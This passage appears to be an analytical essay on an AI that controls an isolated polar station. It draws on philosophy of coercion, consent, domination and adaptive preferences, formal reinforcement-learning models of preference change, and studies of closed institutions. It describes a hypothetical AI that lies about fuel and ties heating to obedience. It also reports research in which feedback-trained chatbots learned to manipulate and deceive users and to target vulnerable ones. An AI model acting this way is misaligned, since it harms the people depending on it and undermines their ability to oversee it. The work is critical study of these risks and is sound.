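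The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this dispute may be mostly verbal, since the ban on boats, rather than the job offer, coerces the islander. The same distinction is useful for the station, where someone who read only the June announcement would find an ordinary reward scheme. They would need the heating records since February to see how the AI had made the reward attractive.

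Turning down the heat doesn't change what the AI owes the residents, but falsely reporting that fuel is low can change what they think it owes them. They may accept 16°C as their fair share and regard four extra degrees as generous. They would then be giving in to a threat they had mistaken for an offer. The moral baseline protects residents only if someone other than the AI can check the fuel.

Joan McGregor defines coercion by bargaining power rather than a baseline. On her account, a stronger party coerces a weaker one if the weaker party depends on it, if it influences whether the weaker party suffers a serious evil such as loss of health or security, and if it takes advantage of this. An AI couldn't avoid meeting these conditions by lowering the heat slowly. The first two hold at the station from the day the last plane leaves, so only the third separates ordinary management from coercion.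 But it is hard to say when the AI is "taking advantage" without a view of how it ought to treat the residents, so her account probably doesn't avoid the moral question.

### Consent inside the station

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act harmless. In an example from *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), a visitor who takes an ornament home does nothing wrong if the owner has given it to him. The AI's defenders might similarly argue that the residents agreed to all this. But *Forms and conditions* (Simmons, 1998) points out that agreement doesn't bind people if someone got it from them by coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage.

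Medical ethics has the most detailed account of valid consent. *Informed Consent*, following Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, says that consent is valid only if a competent person receives the important information, understands it, decides voluntarily and authorises a particular plan. Rules for medical research generally also require that participants can withdraw.

Suppose in May the AI asks each resident for permission to read their private messages and use them to plan meals and shifts. It says this will reduce conflict.

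The residents need to know what the AI will do with the messages, what could go wrong and what else might reduce conflict. An honest AI could tell them this, but they can't find out whether it is honest by asking it. A call to an expert at home would also depend on the AI, which runs the satellite link. Documents they brought with them would help, and so would a second radio the AI doesn't control.

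A competent and voluntary decision isn't enough for consent if the person doesn't understand what she is authorising, as *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues. The station doctor may know that the AI will read her messages but not realise that it could work out whose side she would take in a dispute. Even the AI may be unable to predict how its plans will change her friendships. Her answer could be more meaningful if the AI asked for something narrower, such as permission to keep her off shifts with someone she has just quarrelled with.

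Consent may not be voluntary even if the AI makes no threat, because anyone who refuses will still depend on it for heat until November. Kiener describes a similar argument that confinement and guards' control may make prisoners feel unable to refuse any request, and that this feeling may eventually amount to coercion. The comparison is imperfect because the residents are there by choice and the AI didn't cause the polar night, but they could reasonably worry that refusing would affect their heating. They would have less reason to worry if the heating followed a fixed rule that the AI couldn't alter.

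A resident can withdraw her consent to some things but not to others. She can tell the AI to stop reading her messages, but she can't leave the station, undo a quarrel that the AI's rota has caused, or make the AI unlearn what it has read.

People who cannot leave can still consent to some things. A resident who asks the AI to wake her for an aurora has validly consented to the noise. Her agreement counts for less when it gives the AI more control over things she needs, because she has more to fear from refusing and less chance of reversing her decision.

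### Consent before arrival

The programme could instead ask for consent before anyone leaves home, while applicants can still read what they like, talk to a lawyer and turn down the job. People sometimes consent in advance to losing control. A surgical patient can't withdraw consent under anaesthetic, but the surgeon can rely on what the patient agreed to earlier.

Advance consent works best for specific kinds of influence. An astronomer might ask the AI to hold back upsetting news from home until spring, knowing that she sleeps badly when she worries. If she then asks for the news in July, she has a present wish that conflicts with her earlier one, unlike the anaesthetised patient. Her earlier request is a reason to ask whether she is sure, but a much weaker reason to refuse her, especially if the delay also suits the AI.

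A general clause in the contract would authorise much less. Applicants who read that an AI "will manage information and schedules" may reasonably imagine weather reports and kitchen duty. They wouldn't expect the AI to try to change their votes, and the programme may not know in advance which methods the AI will find effective. Applicants may also have little choice about signing if every polar research job comes with the same clause.

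Some agreements aren't binding even when people understand them. Simmons notes that most legal systems won't enforce an agreement to become a slave, perhaps because people can't give up the right to their own freedom. A contract that let an AI reshape someone's beliefs without limit for a winter would be shorter and milder than slavery, but it would raise the same doubt about whether people can give up that right.

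John Stuart Mill made a related point about marriage in his time, when the law gave a husband everything his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him. Mill thought this gave some ground for treating everything she did after the wedding as coerced. She may have married willingly, but that couldn't show that she agreed to each thing her husband later asked of her, because the law had taken away her means of refusing.

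The residents' consent before arrival is not fully reliable, because they knew little about the AI. The programme could ask again halfway through the winter, when they would know far more about living with it. But that answer would not be fully reliable either, because the AI would have influenced them by choosing their news and company for months.

### The kindly master

Suppose the AI keeps every room at 20°C, passes on all messages promptly and never uses its position to get anything from anyone. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which traces its idea of freedom to ancient Rome, would still see a problem.

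Their standard example is a master who has the right to whip his slaves but leaves them alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, anyone who equates freedom with the absence of interference has to say that these slaves have considerable freedom. Republicans reject that conclusion because the slaves can do as they like only as long as the master lets them.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) holds that one party interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it (for instance, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. It dominates the choice if it can interfere more or less at will. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire an employee for political speech but lets her speak freely at election time. She has latitude but not liberty, because she still depends on the employer's will.

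Domination is most serious when it affects what Pettit calls basic liberties, such as communicating, associating with others and getting resources. The station AI could interfere with all of these by blocking a message, making a friendship inconvenient or lying about the food stores.

People can be dominated without knowing it, but Pettit holds that the dominating party must be aware of its power. For an AI, this raises the earlier question about systems without intentions, though Pettit's definition of an agent is fairly undemanding. It covers any system that can reliably bring about a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. An AI that plans around obstacles could meet this definition whether or not it is conscious. If the AI had no representation of its power over the residents, the people who could give it orders might still dominate the residents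 through it.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the republican argument to superintelligent AI, saying that people who lived under even a benevolent one would be like pets with a kind owner. Professor Luck disagrees in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*. He says that a friendly super-AI might well be very bad, but not because it reduced people's freedom, provided it was the kind of agent that would give people as much freedom as it could while keeping the power to interfere for good reasons.

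Republicans would reply that Luck is relying on the master's character, just as the slaves must. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), Pettit accepts internal restraint as a safeguard against domination only if it disables the power to interfere, as a deep neurosis might. A developer could claim to have trained an AI that can't withhold heat. If this were true, the AI wouldn't dominate anyone through the heating, but the residents would depend on whoever could retrain it.

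*Digital Domination* (2025) makes a similar complaint about existing advertising and social media algorithms, which can influence people subconsciously while giving them little power in return. Most people can leave a social network more easily than an Antarctic station, and some republican accounts of domination treat that difference as important. Frank Lovett's early work included the difficulty of leaving in the definition of domination, so a boss would not dominate a worker who could easily find an equally good job, because she would not depend on the boss enough.

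### Whether this condemns every unequal relation

Critics say that if domination is just the ability to interfere, it is everywhere. A gentle giant could overpower his neighbours, a gifted talker could persuade gullible people to hand over their savings, and a nurse could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Marilyn Friedman would count only actual or attempted interference as domination, so none of the three would dominate anyone just by being able to interfere. But Victoria Costa points out the awkward result that a woman who avoids her husband's interference by flattering and placating him would no longer count as dominated. Residents who attended every briefing to stay on good terms with the AI would be in much the same position.

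The better republican reply is that being physically able to harm someone isn't enough for domination. A nurse who would lose her job and go to prison for harming a patient can't harm him at will. Pettit requires only enough protection for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and he allows that social norms can provide some of it. He also distinguishes having a power from possibly acquiring it, so a simple thermostat doesn't dominate anyone just because a future update could give it control of the station.

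Republicans disagree about what check on power is enough. Lovett used to argue that power stops being arbitrary when publicly known rules reliably constrain it, even if the people subject to it had no say in those rules. On this view, a printed rule that every bedroom gets 20°C would do much to protect the residents. But Lovett accepted that even apartheid might then have ceased to be domination if its officials had followed strict rules, although it would have remained oppressive. Pettit requires that the people subject to a power have some control over it. At the station, this would mean that residents could challenge the heating rule and that someone could change it.

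The reply is harder to apply to an AI than to a nurse. Penalties work on the nurse because she cares about her job and her liberty, but an AI may not care about anything people could take from it. Any penalty would also have to wait until someone could impose it. The residents could smash the computers, but they would lose their heating too. The most dependable checks would therefore take options away from the AI, as a hand-operated heating valve would.

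Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what people object to, which he argues is being another person's inferior. He holds that only individual human beings can be superior or inferior in this sense. This rules out collective bodies as superiors, and would presumably rule out an AI too. On his view, the kindly AI might leave the residents equal. But if it let the youngest technician decide whose room to heat, it could place fifteen people beneath her. This would be less objectionable if her power were brief, limited or easy to escape. Pettit's account seems better at explaining what is wrong with the AI's own power, and Kolodny's at explaining what is wrong with the ranks the AI creates.

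### What contentment shows

By August most of the residents may say they like how the AI runs things. Jon Elster's work on adaptive preferences gives a reason to be cautious about that approval. In the fable he uses, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want different things. People whose preferences adapt in this way can end up more satisfied than their circumstances warrant.

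Suppose an astronomer complains in March that she can read only the news the AI chooses for her. In August she says she never cared much about the news. She is sincere, but she may have stopped wanting other news because she couldn't get it.

People adapt to their surroundings, so even residents who would reject the AI's management if they had a real alternative may say they are content. Their contentment is therefore weak evidence that they would choose it freely. Suppose 90 percent of residents who would freely choose the AI's management say they are content, and 75 percent of those who would reject it say the same. A resident's saying she is content then multiplies the odds that she would choose it by only 1.2, which raises a 50 percent chance to about 55 percent. These numbers are invented, but any group that adapts well will produce a similar result.

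Pettit argues that freedom can't just mean getting what one wants, because people can adapt their wants to their situation. If it did, as IEET's *Freedom* explains, a prisoner would become free by learning to want whatever the warden wanted for him. An AI that controls a group's surroundings has an advantage over the warden, because it can help produce the contentment that it later cites in its own defence.

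But telling the astronomer that she doesn't know what she wants could insult her. Martha Nussbaum assesses adapted wants against an account of what people need for a good life. Terlazzo argues that this approach shows people one kind of respect but not another. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Serene Khader holds instead that we should treat oppressed people as agents who choose reasonably from the few options they have. A plumber who stops objecting to the rota may still dislike it but have concluded that objecting is a waste of time. A cook who enjoys quiet evenings may have enjoyed them before he came south.

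One way to find out is to give the astronomer a month of unfiltered news. If she reads it eagerly, she probably wanted it all along. If she ignores it, her lack of interest is more likely to be her own, though a habit can outlast the restriction that caused it. People can respect her wish not to read the news without treating that wish as permission for the AI to filter the news.

### When dependence removes autonomy

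Dependence can't be the whole problem, because residents of an ordinary city depend on a power company without losing their autonomy. Joseph Raz's account of autonomy helps identify what else matters. *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000) summarises his conditions for autonomy as suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence.

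Raz uses two imaginary people to explain what counts as an adequate range of options. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to live, but his only choices are trivial, such as whether to eat now or a little later. A woman who shares a small island with a fierce animal has to devote all her thought and strength to escaping it, so every choice she makes matters. Neither has an adequate range, which would include both trivial and important choices.

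Residents can depend on the AI for heat without being in either position. If their rooms stay warm whatever they do, they can still choose their friends, argue about the rota and vote as they please. But if the heat depends first on attending briefings, then on sitting with the right people and then on voting the right way, every choice starts to affect their safety, as it does for the woman on the island. By attaching such conditions, the AI can turn control over one necessity into control over the rest of their lives. An AI that asked for nothing in return could still leave residents in the man's position if it made every decision for them except trivial ones, such as what film to watch after dinner.

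Independence is a separate requirement, because someone can have plenty of options and still be subject to another's will. A resident has the same choices whether a storm or an AI keeps a door shut for a week, but only the AI is deciding for her. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* reads Raz's account as deeply relational, meaning that a person's autonomy depends on how others treat her as well as on what she can choose.

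Philosophers also disagree about whether losing bad options matters. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only in the pursuit of good things, a claim *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers too strong. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, argues that some people may need access to immoral options to have an adequate range. The station AI might mean well by locking up the liquor and keeping people apart when they gossip. But residents who can't talk without the AI knowing would find it hard to organise against it.

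How long the restriction lasts also matters. A scientist who gives up most of her options for one winter may have chosen that plan from a wide range at home, and she gets back the options she gave up in November. Someone who spent their whole life under such an AI would need an adequate range of options inside the setting.

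## Formal models of an AI that can change what people want

An AI whose score depends on people's satisfaction can raise that score by giving people more of what they want, or by getting them to want something easier to provide. Formal models show when changing what people want raises the score more. Researchers have separately trained chatbots on users' approval to study whether real systems would find this strategy.

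### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the highest score. Researchers usually describe the task as a series of steps. A state is the situation at one step, such as the temperature of each room and the food left in the store. An action is something the AI can do, such as turning up a heater, and it affects which state is likely to come next. A reward is a number that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

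The standard version uses one fixed scoring rule, which suits a game like chess better than it suits people, whose preferences change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) add the person's "cognitive state", meaning anything that affects how they judge events, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. In this model, the AI's actions can change this state as well as the surroundings. Each cognitive state has its own scoring rule, so a resident whose state changes might give the same evening 2 points in March and 10 in August.

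Sometimes one policy is best by every scoring rule the person could come to have. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because someone has to choose which scoring rule to use. Treating the person's wants as part of the state doesn't avoid the choice, because using a single rule that scores each day by that day's wants already means choosing current wants as the standard.

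### Ten days with one resident

Suppose a glaciologist at the station likes to play cards with the others after dinner. The AI can arrange this, but the others are often tired, so she scores the evenings at 6 out of 10. If the AI serves her present wants for ten days, it earns 60 points.

The AI could instead seat her for two days with people who are quarrelling, and she would score those days at 0. Suppose this puts her off cards, and she comes to prefer watching films alone, which the AI can always supply. She then scores each of the other eight days at 10, giving the AI a total of 80. By her original wants, she would score an evening alone with a film at 2, so the total would be only 16.

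An AI that maximises the total of her daily scores will therefore change her taste. She honestly gives the films 10 out of 10, so the AI doesn't have to falsify anything. Her new taste resembles an adaptive preference, except that the AI restricted her options because the new taste would lead her to give higher scores.

The change loses the AI 12 points over the first two days and gains it 4 points on every later day. Over N days it raises the total score if 10(N − 2) is greater than 6N, which is true once N is more than 5. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible sets of wants. If the change is permanent, and the long-run average score after it is higher than any policy could achieve without it, then every best policy over a long enough horizon makes the change. A larger initial loss only means that the horizon must be longer. If putting the glaciologist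 off cards took a hundred days at 0, the change would still raise the total score after day 250.

### Whose wants should judge

The rule that favours changing the glaciologist scores each day by what the person wants that day. It is appealing because that is the person living through the day, and recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks roughly follow it. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob hates the idea of being shown conspiracy theories but would love them if he came to believe them. Leaving him alone scores 10 points a step. Showing him the first conspiracy theory scores minus 100 and each later one scores 100, so converting him is the best policy over any horizon of three steps or more.

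Judging the whole period by the person's final wants gives the AI even more freedom to manipulate, although people often understand events better in hindsight. The films would still beat the card games by at least 80 to 60, and the two miserable days would stop counting against the AI if the new film-lover looked back on them with approval. Under this rule, converting Bob becomes worthwhile after a single step. The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this rule, because people rate an answer after it has affected them.

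Serving people's initial wants would protect the glaciologist, since those wants favour cards by 60 to 16. But it would also hold people to views they might have outgrown. If Bob already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his wants, the AI would keep showing them to him, and would try to win him back if he changed his mind. Retraining the AI later might not help, because by then Bob might sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories.

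An AI that serves a person's initial wants may even have to change that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. An AI that served his initial wants would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he became.

The most cautious of these rules allows a policy only if it scores at least as highly as having no AI by every set of wants the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one that can't be changed to score higher by one set of wants without scoring lower by another. Suppose the glaciologist's evenings without the AI would be worth 4 points each by her original wants, or 40 in all. The rule then forbids changing her, because that scores only 16.

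But arranging card games might be ruled out too. Suppose the film-lover the glaciologist could become would score an organised card game at 3 and an unplanned evening at 5. The film-lover would veto the card games, even though the glaciologist will never become her if the AI leaves the glaciologist's tastes alone. This is a serious weakness, because the AI may have to do nothing whenever its possible influence is large. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that passes.

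Carroll and colleagues consider four other rules. The first has the AI act on the wants the person would have developed without it, and the second forbids it from causing any departure from those wants. Under either rule, the AI can't help people improve beyond what they would have managed alone, and under the first it can still push the poet into poetry. The third rule treats one set of wants as correct, so somebody has to choose that set. Under the fourth, the AI considers only the next step.

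*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes capping influence instead of forbidding it. It compares how a person's preferences are expected to develop under the AI with how they would develop under a baseline policy, and limits both the total difference over a period and the size of any single shift. This would let the AI introduce the glaciologist to a few films. But the cap depends only on how far someone's wants move, so a small shift could still decide a close vote on whether to keep the AI.

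### Why short-sightedness is not a reliable fix

An AI that looked only five days ahead would gain nothing by changing the glaciologist. Shortening the horizon removes the incentive for any influence that takes longer than that to benefit the AI, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets a click today but makes readers trust the site less tomorrow, so a system with a short horizon is more likely to use it. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

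It is also hard to make sure that a system is short-sighted. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that can do better by changing the people they deal with. A news recommender that has to predict clicks can learn to predict better, or it can make its readership easier to predict, which it might do by changing readers' interests or driving some readers away. Such an incentive is hidden if the system doesn't act on it, for example because the system never sees the later effects of its choices.

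To find out what makes learners act on such incentives, Krueger and colleagues had them play a game against their own previous move. A learner that cooperated lost half a point immediately and gained a full point in the next round. The learners were trained only on their score in the current round, so they should never have cooperated, and with a basic learning method they almost never did. The researchers then trained many learners side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Cooperation often became common, because learners that had cooperated earlier were now receiving the extra points and so were more likely to be copied. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but an AI that spends two days changing someone's tastes is also giving up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

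A simulated news service gave a similar result. The same selection method made recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. Krueger and colleagues had built some drift in users' interests into the simulation. The selection method increased that drift, but only among the more accurate recommenders. They also tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment so that none could benefit from its own earlier changes. This mostly worked in the simple game but not in the news service.

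The station AI can't drive anyone away before November. But if its score came from a weekly survey, the AI could benefit without changing anyone's mind. The score would rise whenever an unhappy resident stopped answering, and if the AI also screened applicants for the next winter, it could raise the score by choosing people who are easy to please.

### Training chatbots on users' approval

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model would learn to win approval by harmful means. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations, using about 128,000 different opening situations.

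The conversations involved four kinds of users. Some wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drug use, and others were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time. A third group asked political questions that revealed their own views. The last group wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool always failed and they couldn't see the error.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The model encouraged drug use and violence, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It also claimed that failed bookings had gone through, or tried to talk users out of their trips.

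In the conversations about harmful habits, the researchers then made most users give sensible feedback. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users and encourage their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. The background notes made the 2 percent easy to spot by describing them as gullible or too reliant on the chatbot, but Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such an explicit label. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original.

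The attempted remedies were unreliable. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful encouragement but improved the model's results on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

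This experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training on approval can teach a model to exploit weaknesses users already have, but the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, too short to show a model gradually changing someone's wants to make them easier to satisfy later. Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, but the training was too unstable to make the model more harmful. No real users took part, and the researchers call the feedback in one of the four settings unrealistic.

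Meta has since trained a chatbot on signals from real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built to predict the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that people had left on about one in a thousand messages. The model's predictions were given some weight in training, alongside helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version that weighted Love most received 28 percent more of the reactions than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent. A milder version received about 10 percent more reactions, and its helpfulness score fell by 4 percent.

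The chatbot became more cheerful. It also began ending conversations too early, because people often leave a heart when they say goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8 percent of the strongest version's replies, up from 0.7 percent. This is a much milder fault than encouraging drug use, and Han and colleagues didn't test whether the chatbot changed what its users wanted. But the largest gains in Love reactions came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people may be more open to influence than when asking for a fact.

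*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) also complicates the result from 2024. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 models in versions of three of the original settings, with half of the simulated users rewarding harmful replies, and measured how much worse each model treated those users than the others. Larger models showed less of this targeting in the conversations about harmful habits (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and targeting), but more in the settings about first-time risks and politics (0.81 and 0.72). A bigger model is therefore not reliably safer or more dangerous. The largest model had only 14 billion parameters, so these trends may not hold in the leading models of 2026.

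The training method matters too. Eshuijs and colleagues used one that compares several replies to the same prompt, so a model is unlikely to pick up harmful behaviour it rarely produces to begin with. The method used in 2024 selected extreme results from a large pool of conversations, which made rare harmful replies more likely to become common.

### What the models leave out

The calculation about the glaciologist assumed that her satisfaction is a number, that the numbers can be added across days, and that a 10 from the film-lover means as much as a 10 from the card player. Philosophers dispute the last two assumptions. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the AI knows every set of wants a person could have and what would bring each one about. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, since choosing between objectives remains hard even with perfect information. That seems right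 for the choice of objective, but because of this assumption, the models can't predict how much a real AI could change anyone.

Most of the rules meant to limit influence also need a baseline, such as what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. At the station, doing nothing would mean no heating. A more useful baseline might be an AI that runs the heating and stays out of people's friendships, but choosing it already requires judging which influence is acceptable.

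Carroll and colleagues mostly model one person, but suggest that the same mathematics could represent a group by its combined preferences. A combined score would hide some of what matters in a group. Suppose twelve residents want music at dinner and four want quiet. The AI could raise total satisfaction by getting the four to want music, and the score would not show whose wants had changed. It would also leave out the residents' influence on one another, although changing one popular person's tastes might change several others'.

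The models also don't distinguish growth from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want an AI trainer to nudge her into exercise. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even on days when she'll be too tired to welcome them. The states, actions and scores are the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the AI's influence on Diana and object to its influence on Bob, but any rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Carroll and colleagues suggest that it may help to let people score the change itself, as well as the days before and after it. The glaciologist could then say that she doesn't mind coming to prefer films, but does mind an AI spoiling her card games to cause that change.

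## What closed settings run by people show

The formal models assume that whoever controls people's surroundings can change what those people want. Prisons, prison camps and mental hospitals give some idea of how often human controllers have managed this. The controllers seem to have been better at changing what people did and whom they trusted than at changing what people believed.

### Total institutions

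A total institution is a place where many people in the same position live and work together for a long time, cut off from the outside and under one formal regime. The sociologist Erving Goffman, who popularized the term, points out in *Characteristics of Total Institutions* that people ordinarily sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities. A total institution removes those divisions and splits the people inside into a large group of inmates and a small supervisory staff.

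Like prisons, ships, barracks and monasteries are closed settings, so a polar station is probably one too, even without an AI. But its crew have no separate staff over them. An AI that ran the station would take on the role that staff have in a prison, and the station leader would be under its control along with the cook and the plumber.

Removing the divisions also lets an authority find out more about a person. Someone can usually grumble at home and be cheerful at work without anyone comparing the two. In a total institution, staff can compare what an inmate says in one place with what he does in another, which is one form of what Goffman calls looping. Human staff have to share notes to do this, but the station AI already has the information because it carries every message and draws up every rota.

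Admission to a closed institution is often humiliating. Jordan, in *Institutional (e.g. prison) settings and mental health*, quotes Goffman's description of it as "a series of abasements, degradations, humiliations". Newcomers lose the idea of themselves that life at home supported, and take up activities that conflict with it. A surgeon who has to ask permission to shave will find it harder to keep thinking of himself as a surgeon. Goffman held that institutions do this systematically but often unintentionally.

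Staff who have taken away ordinary comforts can return a few as privileges for good behaviour. People inside then find a cigarette or an hour outdoors worth obeying for, although few people outside would consider either a reward. The station AI's offer of a warm bedroom to people who attend its briefings works the same way.

Some inmates withdraw into themselves, some openly refuse to cooperate, some settle down and make the best life they can, and some adopt the staff's view of them. Goffman thought the most common course was to mix these responses as needed and stay out of trouble until release. A quiet ward is therefore poor evidence that the patients agree with the staff. Goffman worked from observation rather than measurement, so his account can't show how many people were only pretending.

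### Thought reform in China

During the Korean War, some American prisoners made propaganda broadcasts for their Chinese captors, and many people at home feared that the Chinese had found a way to take over minds. The journalist Edward Hunter had already called this "brainwashing". In 1953 the US Army sent psychologists, including Edgar Schein, to meet the returning prisoners. Schein later described what he learned in *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961).

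The captors had combined intensive political teaching with skilful efforts to break up the prisoners' social structure. Schein concluded that the teaching had largely failed but the social control had worked. Many prisoners collaborated, mostly without changing their politics. This suggests that an AI could get a crew to cooperate without convincing anyone. If the plumber can't tell which of his colleagues would report him, he may do what he is told without believing in it.

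Civilians held in Chinese prisons provided stronger evidence of changed beliefs. After their release, some told reporters that they had been spies, had deserved their punishment and had been treated leniently. Schein and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had spied, and other witnesses described brutal conditions. Almost all the American civilians in the study had reportedly made damaging confessions, but only a small percentage seemed to have become communists. The researchers chose their 15 interviewees because they had been through the full process and had either changed or resisted, so the sample can't show how often the process succeeds.

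The psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. His book *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961) describes a programme with two parts. In confession, people exposed and renounced their past and present "evil". In re-education, they remade themselves on the communist model. The programme was aimed mainly at Chinese people and ran in universities, offices and special "revolutionary colleges" as well as prisons. Lifton grouped the Westerners by their responses as obviously confused, apparent converts or apparent resisters.

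Lifton calls control over all communication in a setting "milieu control". It starts with what people can hear and say to one another, and may eventually affect what they can say to themselves. Someone who never hears others express doubts gets no help in working out her own. Milieu control is the part of Lifton's account closest to the case of the station AI. The other part, in which people confess and criticise one another, would be missing unless the AI also got them to do so.

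The new beliefs often didn't last. Most of the returning prisoners of war soon thought much as they had before, and some of the civilians who had praised their treatment later admitted that it had been harsh. There were exceptions. Lifton devotes a chapter to one of them, a Jesuit priest he calls converted.

The beliefs may still have been sincere. The former prisoners had gone home to places where nearly everyone rejected communism, and they had good reason to reject it too when speaking to an army psychiatrist. Their surroundings may have changed their minds in captivity and again at home. If so, beliefs formed under a controlling AI might fade when a crew flies home in November, but people who lived under it permanently would never return to different surroundings.

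### The dispute over "brainwashing"

Lifton disliked the word "brainwashing" because it suggested a magical method that no one could resist, but he thought the programme behind it was real and powerful. A 1956 US Army report called brainwashing a "popular misconception" and said that government agencies had not found one conclusively documented case among American prisoners in Korea. The CIA spent years looking for a method of its own, using LSD and electric shocks. John Marks, who wrote a history of that research, concluded that by 1963 it had produced no reliable technique.

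In the 1970s and 1980s the argument over brainwashing moved to new religious movements. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied the Unification Church for nearly seven years and rejected the idea that it brainwashed its members. Many people who attended its recruitment meetings never joined, and many who joined later left voluntarily. Another sociologist, Benjamin Zablocki, replied that too many former members describe something like brainwashing to dismiss the idea. American courts have generally refused to hear expert testimony based on the theory.

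Barker's evidence is strong against the claim that some technique is irresistible, but it is weaker on closed settings, because people could walk out of the meetings and prisoners in China couldn't leave. Both sides of the brainwashing debate also concentrate on belief. The captors in Korea got much of what they wanted without changing what prisoners believed, so an AI's critics don't need to show that brainwashing exists.

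### The Stanford prison experiment

In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo and his team turned a basement at Stanford University into a mock prison. They recruited 24 young men and randomly assigned each to be a guard or a prisoner. Within days some guards treated the prisoners cruelly, and the team stopped the study after six days instead of the planned two weeks. Zimbardo and his colleagues said that the guards had received no training in how to behave, and that their aggression came naturally from wearing the uniform and having power.

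The archives contradict this. *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (Le Texier, 2019) drew on them and on interviews with 15 of the participants. *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* (Perry, 2025) reports that the research team coached the guards to dehumanise the prisoners.

Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel give the details in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*. Zimbardo briefed the guards on how to make prisoners feel bored, afraid and powerless. The "warden", a member of the research team, then spent five or six hours with them. The guards had supposedly written the prison's 17 rules, but 11 were copied from an earlier study by the warden. One guard later praised the warden's "very good sado-creative ideas". Another man dropped out after the orientation because he objected to the harassment he expected.

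In a recorded conversation, the warden tried to persuade a reluctant guard to be tougher, saying "we", "us" or "our" 57 times, about once every 30 words. He told the guard that the study might lead to prison reform and would fail if the guards weren't tough enough. Haslam and colleagues call this identity leadership, in which a leader gets people to do harm by presenting it as necessary for a worthy cause they share.

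Their explanation calls for some caution, because two of the three had proposed it before the archive went online, and the research team had recorded less than a tenth of the experiment. The guard on the tape also kept resisting, so the tape shows what the warden tried but not that it worked. But a 1979 study supports their explanation. It gave guards authoritarian, democratic or participatory instructions, and only the authoritarian instructions led to behaviour like that at Stanford.

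The Stanford experiment is therefore weak evidence that power over others is enough to make people cruel, but better evidence that whoever runs a setting can recruit helpers. An AI trying to make the plumber give in could tell a shift leader that the crew's safety depended on being firm with him, without having to threaten the plumber itself.

### The BBC prison study

Reicher and Haslam (2006), in *Rethinking the psychology of tyranny*, report a prison study in which the guards lost control. In December 2001 they placed 15 men in a prison built in a London film studio, and the BBC filmed them for television. They had screened 332 applicants to exclude anyone vulnerable or antisocial. Five men became guards and ten became prisoners, one of whom arrived late. The researchers matched the two groups on authoritarianism, racism and desire for social dominance.

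The guards had keys to every door, could see into the cells, and could give or withhold snacks and cigarettes. They could also lock prisoners in isolation or put them on bread and water. They had better food, beds and clothes than the prisoners. The researchers banned violence and asked the guards to keep the prison running smoothly, but let them decide how.

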